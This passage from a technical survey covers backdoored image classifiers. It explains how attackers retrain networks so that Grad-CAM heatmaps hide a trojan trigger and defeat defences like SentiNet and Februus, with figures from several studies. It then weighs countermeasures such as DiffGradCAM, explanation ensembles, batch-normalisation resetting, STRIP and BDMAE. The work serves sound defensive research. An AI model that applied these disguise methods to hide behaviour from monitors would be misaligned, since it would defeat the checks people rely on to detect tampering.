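An attacker now adds a third map with the value 10 in all four cells, whatever the image shows, and gives it a weight of 5. This adds 5 × 40 = 200 to the score. The attacker also changes the bias to −200, which takes the 200 away again. The score is still 0, but the heatmap is not the same, because Grad-CAM ignores the bias:

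| Cell | From the first two maps | From the third map | New heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Upper right | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Lower left | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Lower right | −2 | 50 | 48 |

The heatmap used to highlight only the sticker in the upper left. Now it is [[52, 50], [50, 48]], which is almost flat, so a mask thresholded at 15% of the maximum covers the whole image.

Grad-CAM gives the third map a high weight because raising its values would raise the score. But no image can raise those values, so the map never influences a prediction. The two networks produce identical outputs for every possible image.

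A defender would soon notice a flat heatmap, because every mask would cover the whole picture. The same method can also create a false peak. If the third map is [[0, 0], [40, 0]] instead, it still adds 200 to the score, and the heatmap becomes [[2, 0], [200, 0]]. The threshold is then 30, so the mask covers only the lower left and misses the sticker.

### Viering and colleagues: any heatmap, at no cost in accuracy

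Viering and colleagues altered a full-sized network, a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, to change its heatmaps. In one version the heatmap was always flat, in another it was always a smiley, and in a third it varied from image to image but was meaningless.

| Network | Accuracy | Distance from the chosen heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.592% | – |
| Flat heatmap | 71.594% | 0.005 |
| Smiley heatmap | 71.594% | 0.011 |
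| Varying, meaningless heatmap | 71.592% | 0.059 |

They scaled every heatmap to a maximum of 1 before measuring the distance, so the networks produced almost exactly the target heatmaps. The differences in accuracy are negligible.

A fourth version had a trigger. Its heatmaps matched the original network's on ordinary images, but when an image contained a small smiley sticker, the heatmap pointed at the sticker, even though the sticker had nothing to do with the prediction. This trojan changes only the heatmap. On images with stickers, the original and altered networks both had an accuracy of 69.048%, so the stickers covered some useful detail but did not switch the label to a target class. An attacker facing SentiNet would want the heatmap to point away from the sticker, and Viering and colleagues note that the trigger could produce any other heatmap instead.

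They conclude that Grad-CAM violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks with the same output for every input should have the same explanation. This matters for trojan defences even if a heatmap is supposed to describe a network's internals, which do differ here. SentiNet and Februus depend on how the prediction would change if a region changed, and that is identical for two networks that agree on every image.

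These attacks are less practical because they alter the network's structure, for instance by adding a filter or a side branch. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user specifies the structure and receives only weights, so the attacker could not add these parts. Someone who downloads a complete model could find the addition by reading the code. Viering and colleagues expected that an attacker could manipulate the heatmaps without changing the structure, because large networks have many more weights than necessary.

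### Heo and colleagues: the same structure, retrained

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that retraining is enough. They took three networks trained on ImageNet and retrained each of them to keep its accuracy while changing its heatmaps in a chosen way. One goal was to highlight the frame of the picture whatever it contained. Another was to dim the regions that the original heatmap had rated highest, and a third was to move the heatmap's centre. These are the results for Grad-CAM, with the success rates measured on 10,000 images:

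| Goal | VGG-19: success | Accuracy | ResNet-50: success | Accuracy | DenseNet-121: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 72.4% | – | 76.1% | – | 74.4% |
| Highlight the frame | 89.2% | 71.5% | 97.3% | 74.2% | 81.8% | 73.7% |
| Dim the top regions | 96.0% | 72.1% | 99.9% | 74.7% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| Move the centre | 81.0% | 70.6% | 67.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% | 72.4% |

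Heo and colleagues found that the retraining lowered accuracy by around 2 percentage points, or 1 point if a prediction counts as correct whenever the right label is among the network's top five. In their main experiments, which also covered layer-wise relevance propagation, the largest loss was 3.1 points. A user might notice a loss of that size, but they would need to know the original network's accuracy to make the comparison.

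The success rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose. For the third goal, they counted a shift of about a tenth of the image's diagonal as a success, which is fairly lenient.

A more ambitious goal was to swap the heatmaps of two classes, so that in a picture of an elephant and a fire truck, the heatmap for "African elephant" would highlight the truck and the truck's heatmap would highlight the elephant. With Grad-CAM, this worked on ResNet-50 in 76.0% of images for the elephant and 87.5% for the truck. It worked in only one direction on VGG-19 and hardly at all on DenseNet-121. Controlling a heatmap precisely therefore seems harder than spoiling it.

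Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed what a network relied on, which would make its new heatmaps correct. They used a DenseNet-121 that they had retrained to dim the highest-scoring regions of its heatmaps. They disturbed the pixels of 10,000 images in order of importance and measured how fast the predictions weakened. When they took the order from the original network's heatmaps, the predictions of the original and retrained networks weakened at almost the same rate. When they took it from the retrained network's heatmaps, the predictions weakened more slowly than with a random order. So the retrained network still relied on the old regions, and its heatmaps highlighted places that mattered less than average.

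None of these networks contained a trojan, but the frame result suggests how such a manipulation could defeat Februus. The defender sets Februus's threshold by checking that repainting the highlighted region reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly. If the heatmap always highlighted the frame, repainting it would have very little effect on accuracy, so the defence would appear to work unusually well while leaving a trigger in the middle of the picture untouched. A person who looked at a few heatmaps would probably notice the problem, so an attacker has reason to change the heatmap only when the trigger is present.

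### The attempt by Februus's authors to hide a trojan

Doan and colleagues tried to build such an attack against their own defence. They trained networks on the Belgian traffic signs both to give the target label to signs with the trigger and to keep the Grad-CAM heatmap of those signs as faint as possible. They repeated the experiment with more or less emphasis on keeping the heatmap faint.

With little emphasis on hiding the trigger, the heatmap hardly changed and Februus still removed the trigger. More emphasis made the attack succeed less often and the network less accurate. The network's average confidence in its predictions also fell below 20%, which a defender could use as a warning sign. Doan and colleagues concluded that the goals of hiding the trigger and keeping the network accurate are "contradictory".

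There is good reason to expect a blank heatmap to conflict with high confidence in the target class. They used a ResNet-18 for this task, and in a ResNet the heatmap's total, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, equals the class score minus a constant. If the heatmap is blank, no cell is positive, so the target's score can't be higher than that constant. The target class can then win only if every other class scores even lower. It would not be surprising if the scores ended up close together, making the model's confidence low.

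But an attacker only needs a heatmap that shows something other than the trigger, not a blank one. The most natural choice is the heatmap the same image would have without the trigger. This heatmap can be as strong as the score requires. To produce it, the network only has to register the trigger's effect in cells over the octagon instead of the sticker, just as a hidden patch can raise the values of neighbouring cells.

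Doan and colleagues do not report trying this. They did try to push the heatmap away from the trigger and to make it random, and saw "similar trends", but they give no figures for either.

### Keeping the heatmap of the untriggered image

In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023), Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger set the missing goal, which they call a full disguise. On a clean image, the network's prediction and heatmap should both be normal. When the trigger is present, the network should predict the target class but produce the same heatmap as it would for the same image without the trigger.

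They started from a ResNet-20 that was 91.9% accurate on CIFAR10. The trigger was a white square with a black border, 4 by 4 pixels, and the target class was "automobile". They also tried heatmaps that were easier to specify. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Heatmap requested for triggered images | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Distance from the requested heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
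| A square | 91.7% | 100% | 0.029 |
| A fixed random pattern | 91.6% | 100% | 0.000 |
| The original heatmap, inverted | 91.0% | 99.7% | 1.149 |
| The heatmap of the untriggered image | 91.3% | 99.9% | 0.113 |

The disguise lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and barely reduced the attack's success. In the example from Noppel and colleagues, an ordinary trojan's heatmap highlights the trigger, while the disguised trojan's heatmap still highlights a dog's head, even though the network classifies the image as "automobile" with full confidence. The inverted heatmap is far from its target by the distance measure, although the attack looks successful. Noppel and colleagues attribute this to the large areas that have to change.

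The two groups' results conflict over random heatmaps, but not over the full disguise, which only one group tried. With random heatmaps, Doan and colleagues saw the attack deteriorate, while Noppel and colleagues reproduced a random pattern almost perfectly and every attack succeeded. The choice of heatmap therefore does not fully explain the deterioration. Noppel and colleagues used the same pattern for every image, and a changing pattern would be much harder to learn. The networks, images and training methods also differed, and the Belgian data has only 4,591 training images for 62 classes, compared with 50,000 for ten in CIFAR10.

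A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that one attempt failed. A successful attack proves that the goals are compatible, at least for that network and those images.

According to Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov targeted SentiNet in this way before Noppel and colleagues did, with a 2021 trojan that preserved the heatmap to evade it.

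The best heatmap for the attacker depends on whether a person or an automatic defence examines it. A person might wonder why the network has highlighted a dog's head as evidence for "automobile", but an automatic defence would not. In a test on Android malware, Noppel and colleagues instead tried to make the explanation list ten harmless features they had picked, because a program labelled "harmless" would look suspicious if the explanation listed its malicious features. Their trigger, a set of ten rare web addresses, made the detector classify all the triggered malware as harmless, and the ten features listed as most important were almost always the ones they had picked. The test used input gradients because the features of a program have no layout that Grad-CAM could map.

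### The test against SentiNet

When SentiNet pastes the highlighted region onto other images, the model classifies most of them as "automobile" if the region is the trigger, but few if it is a dog's head. A disguised trojan therefore makes SentiNet test a harmless region. Because the mask is the same as for the clean image, both of SentiNet's measurements should also be about the same as for that image.

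Noppel and colleagues first measured how much SentiNet's mask overlapped the trigger. They then trained a classifier to tell clean images from triggered ones using SentiNet's two measurements, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They built two versions of the disguised trojan, which differ in how they compare heatmaps. The table gives whichever result was worse for the attacker.

| Mask threshold | Overlap, ordinary trojan | Overlap, disguised trojan | Told apart, ordinary trojan | Told apart, disguised trojan |
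|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.706 | 0.009 | 99.4% | 65.0% |
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.007 | 100% | 59.4% |
| 35% | 0.743 | 0.005 | 100% | 61.9% |
| 45% | 0.723 | 0.004 | 100% | 60.0% |
| 55% | 0.618 | 0.003 | 100% | 63.1% |

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, the 2022 preprint of the same work, has the same conclusion but slightly different figures. In the preprint, the overlap at the 15% threshold fell from about 0.65 to almost zero, and the classifier's accuracy fell from at least 97% to at most 66%.

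The test favoured the defender, because this classifier learned from examples of the attack, whereas SentiNet normally sets its boundary using only clean images. The classifier still did little better than guessing. The small improvement is probably real, since the published rates are all multiples of 1/160, which suggests a test set of 160 points, and guessing on a set that size would usually score between 42% and 58%. Some trace of the trigger may therefore survive in the measurements, but the classifier was wrong more than a third of the time, which makes it useless as a detector in practice.

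Lowering the threshold does not help, because even the mask at 15% of the maximum was almost entirely clear of the trigger.

### The test against Februus

The published version also reports a test of Februus:

| Trojan | Accuracy before Februus | Accuracy after | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.5% | 85.6% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Disguised, first version | 91.4% | 84.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
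| Disguised, second version | 91.9% | 84.7% | 99.9% | 100% |

Februus stopped most of the attacks that used the ordinary trojan and almost none that used the disguised one. With the disguised one, it repainted part of the dog and left the trigger in the picture, so the network still gave the attacker's answer. The user would have lost about seven percentage points of accuracy by running the defence, without being protected or warned.

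This copy of Februus was not as well tuned as the original. Doan and colleagues lost 0.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR10 and let 0.25% of attacks through, and their limit of a 2% loss would have ruled out the settings used here. If the extra loss came from removing more of each image, the defence again had an advantage, since a larger removed area is more likely to contain the trigger. If it came from a poorer generator, better repainting would still not have helped, because the trigger was outside the removed area.

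### What the attacker needs

All of this assumes an attacker who controls the training itself, such as a company that returns finished weights or a person who republishes a popular model. Adding mislabelled images to somebody else's training data would not be enough, because the data specifies labels and not heatmaps. But once the network is deployed, anyone with the right sticker can trigger the attack, with no further computation and no access to the camera.

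The CIFAR10 images in these tests were only 32 pixels wide. Noppel and colleagues argue that this made their task harder, since small images are less forgiving of manipulation, but the argument is not very strong for Grad-CAM. Their heatmap had 8 by 8 cells, about as many as a standard ResNet produces for an image 224 pixels wide, so the attack had to control a similar number of values in either case. Heo and colleagues provide the best evidence that image size is no great obstacle. They changed the heatmaps of three large networks on ImageNet, though without a trojan. An attack that fully disguised a trojan on large photographs would have to combine the two results.

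The preprint mentions that the disguise changed the network's weights considerably more than an ordinary trojan did, which could help a defender detect it. However, the defender would need the original weights for comparison, and could use those instead of the suspect ones.

A more serious limitation is that a network trained to fool one heatmap method usually does not fool another. Noppel and colleagues tested this with networks whose trigger changed the heatmap to a square but did not change the label. Each row of the table represents a network trained to control one method. The numbers are distances from the attacker's target heatmap, so low values mean the attack worked. Relevance-CAM, the third method, weights feature maps by layer-wise relevance propagation instead of gradients.

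| Method the network was trained to control | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.120 | 1.517 | 1.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.315 | 0.043 | 0.350 |
| Relevance-CAM | 2.310 | 0.581 | 0.057 |
| All three | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Heatmap manipulation transfers to some extent between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which both combine feature maps from late in the network, but hardly at all to or from input gradients. Heo and colleagues also found that transfer was uneven. On VGG-19, retraining to swap the relevance-propagation maps of the elephant and the fire truck also swapped their Grad-CAM heatmaps in 96.5% of images. But retraining to make Grad-CAM highlight the frame made relevance propagation highlight it in at most 5.8% of images on any network.

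The last row of the table shows that an attacker can prepare for several methods at once. A network with the full disguise against all three kept an attack success rate of 100%, although it matched the requested Relevance-CAM maps much less closely than the Grad-CAM ones. Its reported accuracy on clean images, 95% or 96%, is higher than the original network's 91.9%, but all the accuracies in that experiment are whole percentages, so they may come from only about a hundred images.

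Noppel and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot know which method a defender will use, and that preparing for all of them is probably impractical. This is a fair point if the defender keeps the choice secret, but it doesn't apply to someone who runs SentiNet or Februus as published, because an attacker can learn from either paper that the defence uses Grad-CAM.

Methods that ignore the network's internals can also be manipulated. LIME uses the predicted probabilities, which can vary considerably without changing the top class. Noppel describes attacks called Makrut that exploit this to control the explanations of LIME and of SHAP, a related method. One is a trojan that moves the highlighted area away from the trigger towards the opposite corner. The Makrut attacks can work through poisoned training data alone.

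### Poisoned data combined with changes to the image

Noppel also reports an attack on Grad-CAM, called a composite attack, that does not need control of training. The attacker first plants an ordinary trojan by poisoning 1% of the training data. Later, when using the trigger, the attacker also makes faint changes to the rest of the image, computed to give that image a chosen heatmap.

The tests again used ResNet-20 networks and CIFAR10. The table compares the composite attack with an ordinary trojan and with an explanation-aware backdoor, the kind that has the heatmap built into the network. The numbers are distances from the requested Grad-CAM heatmap:

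| Requested heatmap | Ordinary trojan | Explanation-aware backdoor | Composite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A square | 0.283 | 0.047 | 0.073 |
| A square in the corner opposite the trigger | 0.148 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| The heatmap of the untriggered image | 0.124 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| The heatmap of some other image | 0.127 | – | 0.001 |

The trigger worked in 99.6% of cases for the ordinary trojan and in every case for the other two. The composite attack imitated realistic heatmaps best of the three, and it lets the attacker pick a different heatmap for each image. The last row has no entry for the explanation-aware backdoor because the attacker has to choose that attack's heatmaps during training.

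These results answer a question that Februus left open. In that paper, Doan and colleagues designed their noise only to move the heatmap, and noise strong enough to do that also stopped the trojan from working. The changes in the composite attack are also meant to support the target label, and they did not weaken the trojan.

The composite attack hides the trigger less completely, however. Noppel measured what share of the trigger fell inside the mask when the requested heatmap was a square in the opposite corner:

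| Mask threshold | Ordinary trojan | Explanation-aware backdoor | Composite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 39% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| 50% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 70% | 60% | 0% | 3% |

The attacker cannot alter the trigger's pixels, and the heatmap is hardest to control near pixels that stay fixed. In a separate test on networks without a trojan, Noppel left one quarter of each image unaltered. The heatmap differed more from the target in that quarter (0.137) than in the other three (0.099 to 0.105).

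This matters more for SentiNet than for Februus, because SentiNet's threshold of 15% lies in the range where the mask still caught a fair part of the trigger, while at Februus's thresholds of 50% to 80% it caught almost none. It is unclear whether a fragment of the trigger would be enough for SentiNet to raise an alarm, because Noppel measured the overlap but did not run either defence against the composite attack.

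The attacker also needs a copy of the exact network. When Noppel computed the changes for one trojaned network and tried them on two others with the same structure, the trigger still worked at least 99.8% of the time, but the heatmaps were about as far from the ones the attacker wanted as an ordinary trojan's. An attacker who had only poisoned a public dataset would not normally have the victim's trained weights. Since the changes cover the whole picture and are different for every image, the attack suits uploaded image files rather than physical triggers such as a sticker on a sign.

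## Protecting the heatmap, and checks that do not depend on it

Some defences try to make the heatmap harder to manipulate by changing the method that computes it or the network it describes. Others look for triggers without computing any heatmap from the suspect network. The first approach needs a clear goal, because some meanings of a "robust" heatmap would help the attacker.

### What robustness means for an explanation

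Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on explanations, build definitions of robustness from two parts. One part says which pairs of inputs to compare, and the other says how similar their explanations must be. A typical definition is

if *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ δ and *F*(*x*) = *F*(*x*′), then *D*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*x*′)) ≤ ε

Here *F*(*x*) is the predicted class, *h*(*x*) is the heatmap, *d* measures the difference between two images, and *D* measures the difference between two heatmaps. Two similar images with the same predicted class must have similar heatmaps. This rules out attacks that use faint changes to the image to move the heatmap without changing the predicted class.

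The definition does not apply to a trojan, because a successful trigger changes the label. Dropping the same-label condition would make things worse, because the heatmap of a triggered image would then have to stay close to that of the clean image, which is the goal of a full disguise. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that every definition of this type helps an attacker who wants the heatmap to stay the same. A defender could instead require the heatmap to change whenever the label does, but that would help an attacker who is content with any wrong heatmap.

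SentiNet and Februus, however, need a mask that covers the trigger whenever the trigger determines the prediction. Stability does not provide this form of faithfulness. For example, the network that Viering and colleagues altered to show a smiley for every image has almost perfectly stable heatmaps. A heatmap that moves from a dog's head to its tail when the trigger appears satisfies the rule about change, but Februus would still leave the trigger in place.

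Existing guarantees also concern stability. One method in the survey averages explanations over many noisy copies of an image, which gives a probabilistic guarantee that a certain share of the top-ranked pixels stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the image. The guarantees in the survey apply to explanations based on input gradients, and Noppel and Wressnegger list extending them to other methods as an open problem.

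### Explaining differences between class scores

Grad-CAM explains one class score, but the network's prediction depends on how the scores compare. With two classes, the probability of the first is

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*y*₁ − *y*₂))

Class scores of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101. A component that adds 100 to both scores could dominate the Grad-CAM heatmap without affecting the prediction.

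Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, therefore replace the class score with its lead over the other classes. In the version they recommend for general use, with *C* classes, this is

Δᶜ = *y*ᶜ − (1/(*C* − 1)) Σⱼ *y*ʲ, summed over every class *j* other than *c*

The rest of the calculation is the same as in Grad-CAM. If an attacker adds the same quantity *g* to every score, the first term and the average of the others both rise by *g*, so Δᶜ and its gradients stay the same.

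DiffGradCAM removes only the part of a feature map's weight that all the classes share. The earlier example of a manipulated network had an extra feature map with the value 10 in every cell and a weight of 5. If the map has that weight for every class, DiffGradCAM gives it a weight of 5 − 5 = 0 and it disappears from the heatmap. But if it has that weight only for "speed limit", and a bias of −200 cancels its effect on the score, DiffGradCAM gives it a weight of 5 − 0 = 5 and the heatmap is as distorted as before.

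To test the method, Piland and colleagues retrained four ImageNet networks for one epoch to make their heatmaps highlight the border of the picture. They then measured the mean squared difference between each network's heatmaps before and after retraining, on 5,000 photographs. Lower values mean more resistance:

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
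| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++ | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

DiffGradCAM changed much less than Grad-CAM on three networks and slightly more on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++ was already about as resistant as DiffGradCAM on those three, and using score differences improved it very little. Small gaps in these results may not mean much, because HiResCAM should match Grad-CAM exactly on a ResNet if both use the last layer, yet the published scores are 0.217 and 0.232.

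Piland and colleagues describe their method as "not susceptible" to this kind of manipulation, which is too strong given the ConvNeXt result. They did not report retraining a network against DiffGradCAM itself, and their networks contained no trojan. A full disguise could probably still work against DiffGradCAM, since the target class's lead, like its score, can come from cells away from the trigger. Still, a defender loses almost nothing by switching, because the two methods produce nearly identical heatmaps on unaltered networks and each takes about 50 milliseconds.

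### Combining several explanation methods

A network trained to fool one heatmap method often fails to fool another, so a defender can compute several heatmaps and average them. Rieger and Hansen proposed this in 2020. Noppel and Wressnegger consider such ensembles more robust than single methods.

The benefit of averaging depends on how many methods the attacker has fooled and on the threshold. Suppose a defender averages three heatmaps, each scaled to a maximum of 1. If one peaks on a dog's head and two on the trigger, the head averages 0.33 and the trigger 0.67, so the trigger is the hottest spot. If two peak on the head, the trigger has half the maximum value. SentiNet's 15% threshold would still include it, but Februus's 70% threshold would not. If the attacker has fooled all three methods, averaging does not help.

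That last case is realistic, since Noppel and colleagues trained one network to control the heatmaps from three methods at once. An ensemble therefore helps most when the defender picks methods that work in different ways and keeps the choice secret. Disagreement between the methods is weak evidence of manipulation by itself, since they often disagree on unmanipulated networks.

The survey also describes tangent space projection, which keeps only the parts of an explanation that match the ways real images vary. It relies on the data rather than the network's weights, and Noppel and Wressnegger describe it as effective against manipulated models. However, it might suit trojan defences badly, because if a trigger never appears in clean data, the projection could remove the trigger from the heatmap along with the attacker's distortions.

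### Smoother networks and adversarial training

The limit that Dombrowski and colleagues derived for changes in a gradient heatmap becomes tighter if the network replaces ReLU with a rounded version, called softplus, and uses a small β:

softplus(*v*) = (1/β) log(1 + *e*^(β*v*))

With β = 5, the function is 0.14 at *v* = 0, where ReLU is 0, and its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1.

This remedy is for attackers who change the image, but Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, tested it against attackers who change the model. They trained CIFAR10 networks with β = 5 and concluded that three types of explanation-aware attack still succeeded, because the attacked networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps had a median rank correlation below 0.3 with the originals. This is convincing evidence for the two attacks meant to change the heatmap.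 The third, a full disguise, is meant to preserve the heatmap, so a low correlation would suggest that it had partly failed.

Adversarial training is another way to make a network less sensitive. During training, it repeatedly finds the small change to each image that does the most harm and teaches the network to answer correctly anyway. If every pixel can change by up to ε, a nearly linear score *s* can change by up to

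ε Σᵢ |∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ|

so the training tends to shrink this sum. A penalty on a sum of absolute values usually pushes many of the terms to zero, which produces heatmaps with few highlighted pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for two-layer networks trained with a close relative of adversarial training, in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited neurons and ever smaller changes. Their theorem explains why the heatmaps are sparse, which is a separate matter from whether an attacker can move them.

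The effect on stability is mixed. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training made heatmaps more stable when they added random noise to the image. But it worsened output-side stability, which compares the change in the heatmap with the change in the network's scores. Bhusal and colleagues then added a block that blurs the feature maps early in the network. These are the results for input gradients, where a lower instability score is better:

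| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Output-side instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 11.77 |
| CIFAR10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 2.77 |

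Blurring recovered more than half of the lost stability on two datasets but almost none on CIFAR10, and the networks remained less stable than ordinary ones on this measure. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points. The experiments did not cover Grad-CAM, and they measured stability under changes that were not designed to move the heatmap.

A more basic obstacle for trojan defences is that whoever trains the network has to apply these remedies, and in the most dangerous case the attacker trains it. The remedies could still help users who train their own networks on data from strangers, where the threat is an ordinary trojan combined with faint changes to the image.

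### Discarding parameters that carry the attack

Kadir and colleagues also designed a defence for networks that have already been attacked. It alters batch normalisation, a step that follows the convolutional layers in many networks. During use, batch normalisation turns each value *z* in a feature map into

*a* × (*z* − μ)/σ + *b*

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation stored from training, and *a* and *b* are numbers the network learned for that map. The defence computes the mean and standard deviation afresh from the images being classified, and drops *a* and *b* altogether. It requires no retraining and no knowledge of the trigger.

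Kadir and colleagues chose this step after comparing networks before and after an attack. When batch normalisation was present and trainable, the other layers changed less than when it was absent or frozen. They inferred that its learned numbers carry much of the attack. They then tested ResNets trained on CIFAR10 and German traffic signs (GTSRB), including these networks manipulated to control Grad-CAM:

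| Attack | Dataset | Attack success rate before | After | Accuracy on triggered images before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, false heatmap | CIFAR10 | 100% | 1% | 10% | 84% |
| Wrong label, heatmap preserved | CIFAR10 | 100% | 0% | 10% | 83% |
| Wrong label, false heatmap | GTSRB | 100% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Wrong label, heatmap preserved | GTSRB | 100% | 0% | 6% | 95% |

These are the best published figures here against a full disguise. They come from disabling the trojan rather than exposing it in the heatmap. In the second row, the heatmaps were close to the originals both before and after the defence.

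Results were worse for networks whose attackers had targeted input gradients. On GTSRB, 57% of full-disguise attacks still worked, and the network labelled only 25% of triggered images correctly. The tables report accuracy on clean images only for the attack that changes just the heatmap. On CIFAR10, that accuracy was 91% with and without the defence. This is surprising because the defence deprives later layers of inputs they were trained to use, so the result is worth testing on larger networks.

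The defence works best with more than five images at a time, although attack success was also very low with a single image. An attacker can avoid it by choosing a network without batch normalisation. Kadir and colleagues found that full-disguise attacks on such networks succeeded every time, and left defending these networks to future work. They argue that an attacker who kept batch normalisation but put the trojan elsewhere would lose accuracy on clean images. That may protect a user who specifies the network's structure, but not one who downloads a finished model. Vision transformers usually use a different type of normalisation, so the defence would need adapting for them.

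### STRIP: mixing the input with other images

A manipulated heatmap cannot affect a check that uses only the network's predictions. Noppel and Wressnegger expect such detectors to work about as well against explanation-aware attacks as against ordinary ones, but list measuring this as an open problem.

The standard example is STRIP. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming image with 100 clean images, one at a time, and classify the blends. A clean 8 mixed with a 3 might look like either digit or neither, so the network should be unsure. If the 8 carries a trigger, the network should confidently give the target class for nearly every blend. STRIP measures the uncertainty by average entropy:

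*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *p*ₙᵢ log₂ *p*ₙᵢ

*N* is the number of blends, and *p*ₙᵢ is the probability of class *i* for blend *n*. A blend with probabilities of 50% and 50% contributes 1 bit, and one with 99% and 1% contributes 0.08 bits. STRIP flags an image if *H* is unusually low.

The formula for *H* measures how unsure the network is about each blend separately, although Gao and colleagues describe *H* as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the network predicted a different digit for every blend with complete confidence, *H* would be zero and STRIP would flag the image, even though the predictions varied.

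The defender sets the threshold from clean images. In one CIFAR10 test, *H* averaged 0.97 on clean images with a standard deviation of 0.30. If *H* is normally distributed, a 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27. Gao and colleagues used 0.28, and every triggered image fell below it. At the same false alarm rate, STRIP missed no triggered images in the other CIFAR10 test or on German traffic signs. On handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of the images triggered by a small square.

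A cartoon trigger spread over the whole CIFAR10 image at 70% transparency defeats defences that cut out a region, but STRIP detected it without errors. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 that classification takes.

STRIP's main weakness is a trigger that works only on some classes. Gao and colleagues trained a network to react to the trigger on seven of the ten CIFAR10 classes, where it succeeded 98.2% of the time. Blending presumably obscures the object as well as the background, so the trojan often isn't activated and the entropy rises. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender has examples of them. It also misses most triggers that are only moderately reliable, as the tests on visual prompts showed.

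Leaving out the heatmap removes one target for an adaptive attacker, but an attacker who controls training can still target the entropy directly. Gao and colleagues considered such an attack. According to *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the attack they considered made the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap but left them abnormally high, which a defender could notice. The 2020 paper's own attack kept the entropies close to their original distribution on handwritten digits, so a threshold could no longer separate clean images from triggered ones.

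### Mask and Restore: rebuilding the image piece by piece

Sun and colleagues' *Mask and Restore* introduces BDMAE, a defence that locates the trigger with a publicly available masked autoencoder instead of the suspect network's heatmap. BDMAE needs only the suspect network's predicted labels, so it also works with a model behind a cloud service.

The autoencoder works on a grid of 14 by 14 patches, and BDMAE hides 75% of them at a time. After many repetitions, every patch has two scores:

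- The image score is high where the restored picture differs from the original. It works best for large or complicated triggers, because the autoencoder is unlikely to reinvent them.
- The label score is high for patches that were often hidden when the predicted label changed. It works best for small triggers.

Both scores are noisy at first. BDMAE refines them over ten rounds by hiding connected groups of suspicious patches, since most triggers are continuous shapes. If hiding a group changes the label, BDMAE raises the scores in that group. Finally, it repaints the highest-scoring patches at several thresholds and merges the results into one image for the classifier.

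Averaged over several patch triggers, the version with the larger autoencoder gave these accuracies:

| Dataset | Clean images before | After | Triggered images before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 0.9% | 91.1% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 98.4% | 1.4% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 83.9% | 9.7% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 72.6% | 0.5% | 76.1% |
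| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 69.5% | 0.2% | 73.9% |

Sun and colleagues say that BDMAE purifies triggered images without compromising clean ones. This is true of the small images, but on ImageNet with 100 classes, clean accuracy fell by nearly 13 points. The network was then more accurate on triggered images than on clean ones, probably for the same reason as with Februus on traffic signs.

BDMAE was less effective against triggers that vary between images. When the triggers were irregular curves, 13.0% of attacks still succeeded on CIFAR10 and 27.4% on German traffic signs. None of the attacks in the main tests was designed to evade BDMAE, but an attacker could do so with an existing method. BDMAE only looks for triggers that fill a small area, so a pattern blended into the whole picture gets past it almost every time.

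### Run-time detectors in 2025 and 2026

Several later detectors keep STRIP's basic idea but disturb the input or the network differently. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same. TeCo applies common image corruptions, such as blur, and compares how severe each one must be to change the label. IBD-PSC amplifies the network's batch normalisation parameters instead of changing the image.

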